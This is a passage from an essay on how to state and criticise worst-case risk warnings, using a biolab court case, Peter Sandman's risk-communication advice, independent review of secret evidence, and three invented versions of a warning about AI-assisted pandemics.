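A biological case arose under state law when Boston University planned a laboratory in the city's crowded South End to study the most dangerous pathogens. The university's environmental report treated an escape of anthrax as the worst case and found little danger to the public. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and the laboratory would be able to study diseases that do.

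In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a ruling that the state's environment secretary had acted arbitrarily in approving the report. The report had not examined the release of a contagious pathogen, or whether one would do less harm at a less crowded site.

The university had chosen a worst case that was too mild, the opposite mistake from piling one misfortune on another. The question about other sites concerned Δp and the loss. The residents had little reason to demand that the laboratory move if moving it would hardly change how far a disease spread, but nobody could know whether it would without comparing the sites. The court did not forbid the laboratory, which opened after further risk assessments.

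### Awful and unlikely

Sandman's rule is that anyone describing a worst case should say both that it is awful and that it is unlikely. Most of his clients wanted to reassure people, so they tended to forget to say it was awful, while people who issue warnings tend to forget to say it is unlikely.

Sandman compares the audience to people on a seesaw. Someone with mixed feelings about a danger tends to take whichever side the speaker neglects. American factories had to tell their neighbours about the worst accident they could have. When managers insisted that it was very improbable, the neighbours usually talked about how terrible it would be, but when managers dwelt on the number of possible deaths, somebody soon asked whether it wasn't actually very unlikely. If Sandman is right, a campaigner who speaks only of millions of deaths from AI-designed viruses invites listeners to dismiss the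 idea as far-fetched.

His evidence is mostly his own experience as a consultant, and he says the effect may be brief. But the advice doesn't depend on the seesaw, since listeners need both facts to decide.

Sandman thinks campaigners can be as vivid as they like about how bad the worst case would be, but he objects when they exaggerate its probability or their own confidence. U.S. intelligence agencies lost credibility after the United States found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, because they had sounded sure. If they had said that such weapons were possible and extremely dangerous, finding none would have damaged their credibility less.

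He also notices that the public forgives false alarms more readily than false reassurance, just as we prefer a smoke alarm that goes off too often to one that fails in a fire. He thinks this is probably for the best. But it means that people who issue warnings face little outside pressure to be accurate about probability, so they have to hold themselves to that standard.

### When the reasons are secret

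The best excuse for withholding reasons is that the details could help an attacker, and both Righetti and Anthropic have used it. Sandman generally wants organisations to open their emergency plans to the public, but he accepts occasional exceptions for security, especially when the worst case is a terrorist attack. He adds that an organisation can acknowledge that a deliberate attack is possible without helping anyone carry one out.

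The danger of publishing details justifies less secrecy than people sometimes claim. A description of a laboratory method may be dangerous to publish, but an author can safely say what a safeguard will cost, who will pay for it and when it will end. An overall probability is usually safe to publish too, although publishing each factor could show an attacker which obstacle matters most. In that case the author can publish the total and its range, and have someone trustworthy check the factors.

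Independent review is the obvious substitute for publication. The National Research Council found mathematical mistakes in the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment that readers could not have found from its conclusions alone.

The value of a review depends on who chooses the reviewers. In an invented example, we start out 50% confident that a secret warning is sound. A strict reviewer would endorse 90% of sound warnings and 30% of unsound ones, so an endorsement raises our confidence to 75%. A second endorsement, from an equally strict reviewer working independently, raises it to 90%. But if the company picks a friendly reviewer who would endorse 90% of sound warnings and 80% of unsound ones, that reviewer's endorsement alone raises our confidence from 50% to only 53%.

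A company that wants people to believe its secret evidence should let someone else pick the reviewers, show the reviewers everything, and let them publish their conclusions and disagreements. The reviewers should also write down their own estimates before they see the company's. Righetti's reviewers did not do this.

Even without a review, someone whose evidence is secret can make a public forecast that others can check. For example, a person who claims to know that the next models will greatly help beginners could predict the result of a laboratory trial. A wrong prediction would give others a reason to trust the secret evidence less, though a correct one would not prove that an epidemic is likely.

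### One warning, written three ways

Here is an invented warning of a familiar kind:

> Terrorists could use AI to create a pandemic. We cannot take that chance. The government must act before it is too late.

It does not say what the government should do, so nobody can work out the cost. With invented figures, an expected-value version might read:

> We think AI will raise the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a 90% credible interval from 0.01 to 0.7. The estimate comes from laboratory trials and from our judgement of how many people would attempt an attack, and that judgement is the weakest part. Such an epidemic would kill about a million people. A law requiring AI companies to screen requests about dangerous pathogens would remove only about a quarter of the added risk, because attackers could still download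 other models. That would save 500 lives a year on average, though in most years it would save nobody. The law would cost the companies and their customers $1 billion a year, and some biologists would wait longer for answers. We would drop the proposal if new evidence put the added risk below 0.05 points.

The final figure is close to the break-even point. At 0.05 points the law would save 125 lives a year, worth about $1.1 billion at $8.75 million each. Part of the credible interval lies below the break-even point, so readers can see that the authors might be wrong about the law even if they are right about the danger.

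A possibility version asks for less:

> An anonymous user could ask an AI model why an attempt to make a contagious virus had failed, and get an answer that is hard to find elsewhere. We do not know how likely this is, but developers should withhold such answers from anonymous users. The same answers could help someone make a vaccine, so any researcher who can prove their identity should get access within two days. We would not support this measure if it cost more than $100 million a year or if honest researchers often lost access. Our argument does not justify any wider restriction on AI. The measure should end after two years unless independent testers find that the models still give such help.

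A threshold version could use the limit on risk worked out earlier from Righetti's figures:

A developer should add stronger protections to any model that enables at least three in every hundred STEM graduates to make a dangerous virus when they would otherwise have failed. On our central estimates, a model at this threshold adds about 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, which is the most we think the public should accept. The developer should assume a model has crossed the threshold until a large enough trial rules that out. If would-be attackers are ten times rarer than we think, the threshold should rise to about thirty in a hundred.

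All three are much longer than the original, too long for a minister to read out in half a minute on the radio. She could still say that an attack is unlikely in any given year but could kill a million people, and that the safeguard she wants would cost $1 billion a year and remove a quarter of the added danger. She could publish the rest in a document for journalists and opponents to read.

### What critics owe in return

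A critic should answer the argument the other person made. For the expected-value version, the critic should say which number is wrong and offer a better one, rather than just call the argument speculation. The critic might argue, for example, that the law would remove a twentieth of the added risk instead of a quarter. The law would then save 100 lives a year, worth $875 million, and would no longer pay for itself. A critic who thinks nobody can estimate these numbers should explain how the government ought to decide without them.

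Calling an attack improbable isn't enough to rebut the possibility version, because the authors have already admitted that they don't know how likely one is and have proposed a low-cost measure. A critic could instead show that the withheld answers are easy to find in textbooks, that the measure would cost far more than $100 million, or that the two-day check would exclude researchers working on a vaccine. A critic of the threshold version could dispute the 0.1 points or the calculation that converts them into three graduates in a hundred.

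Sandman's rule applies to critics as well. Someone who tells the public that an AI-assisted epidemic is very unlikely should also say how many people it could kill and what result would change their mind. A critic who dismisses the danger because the trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to beginners should say, before the next trial, how large a benefit would persuade them to take the danger seriously.
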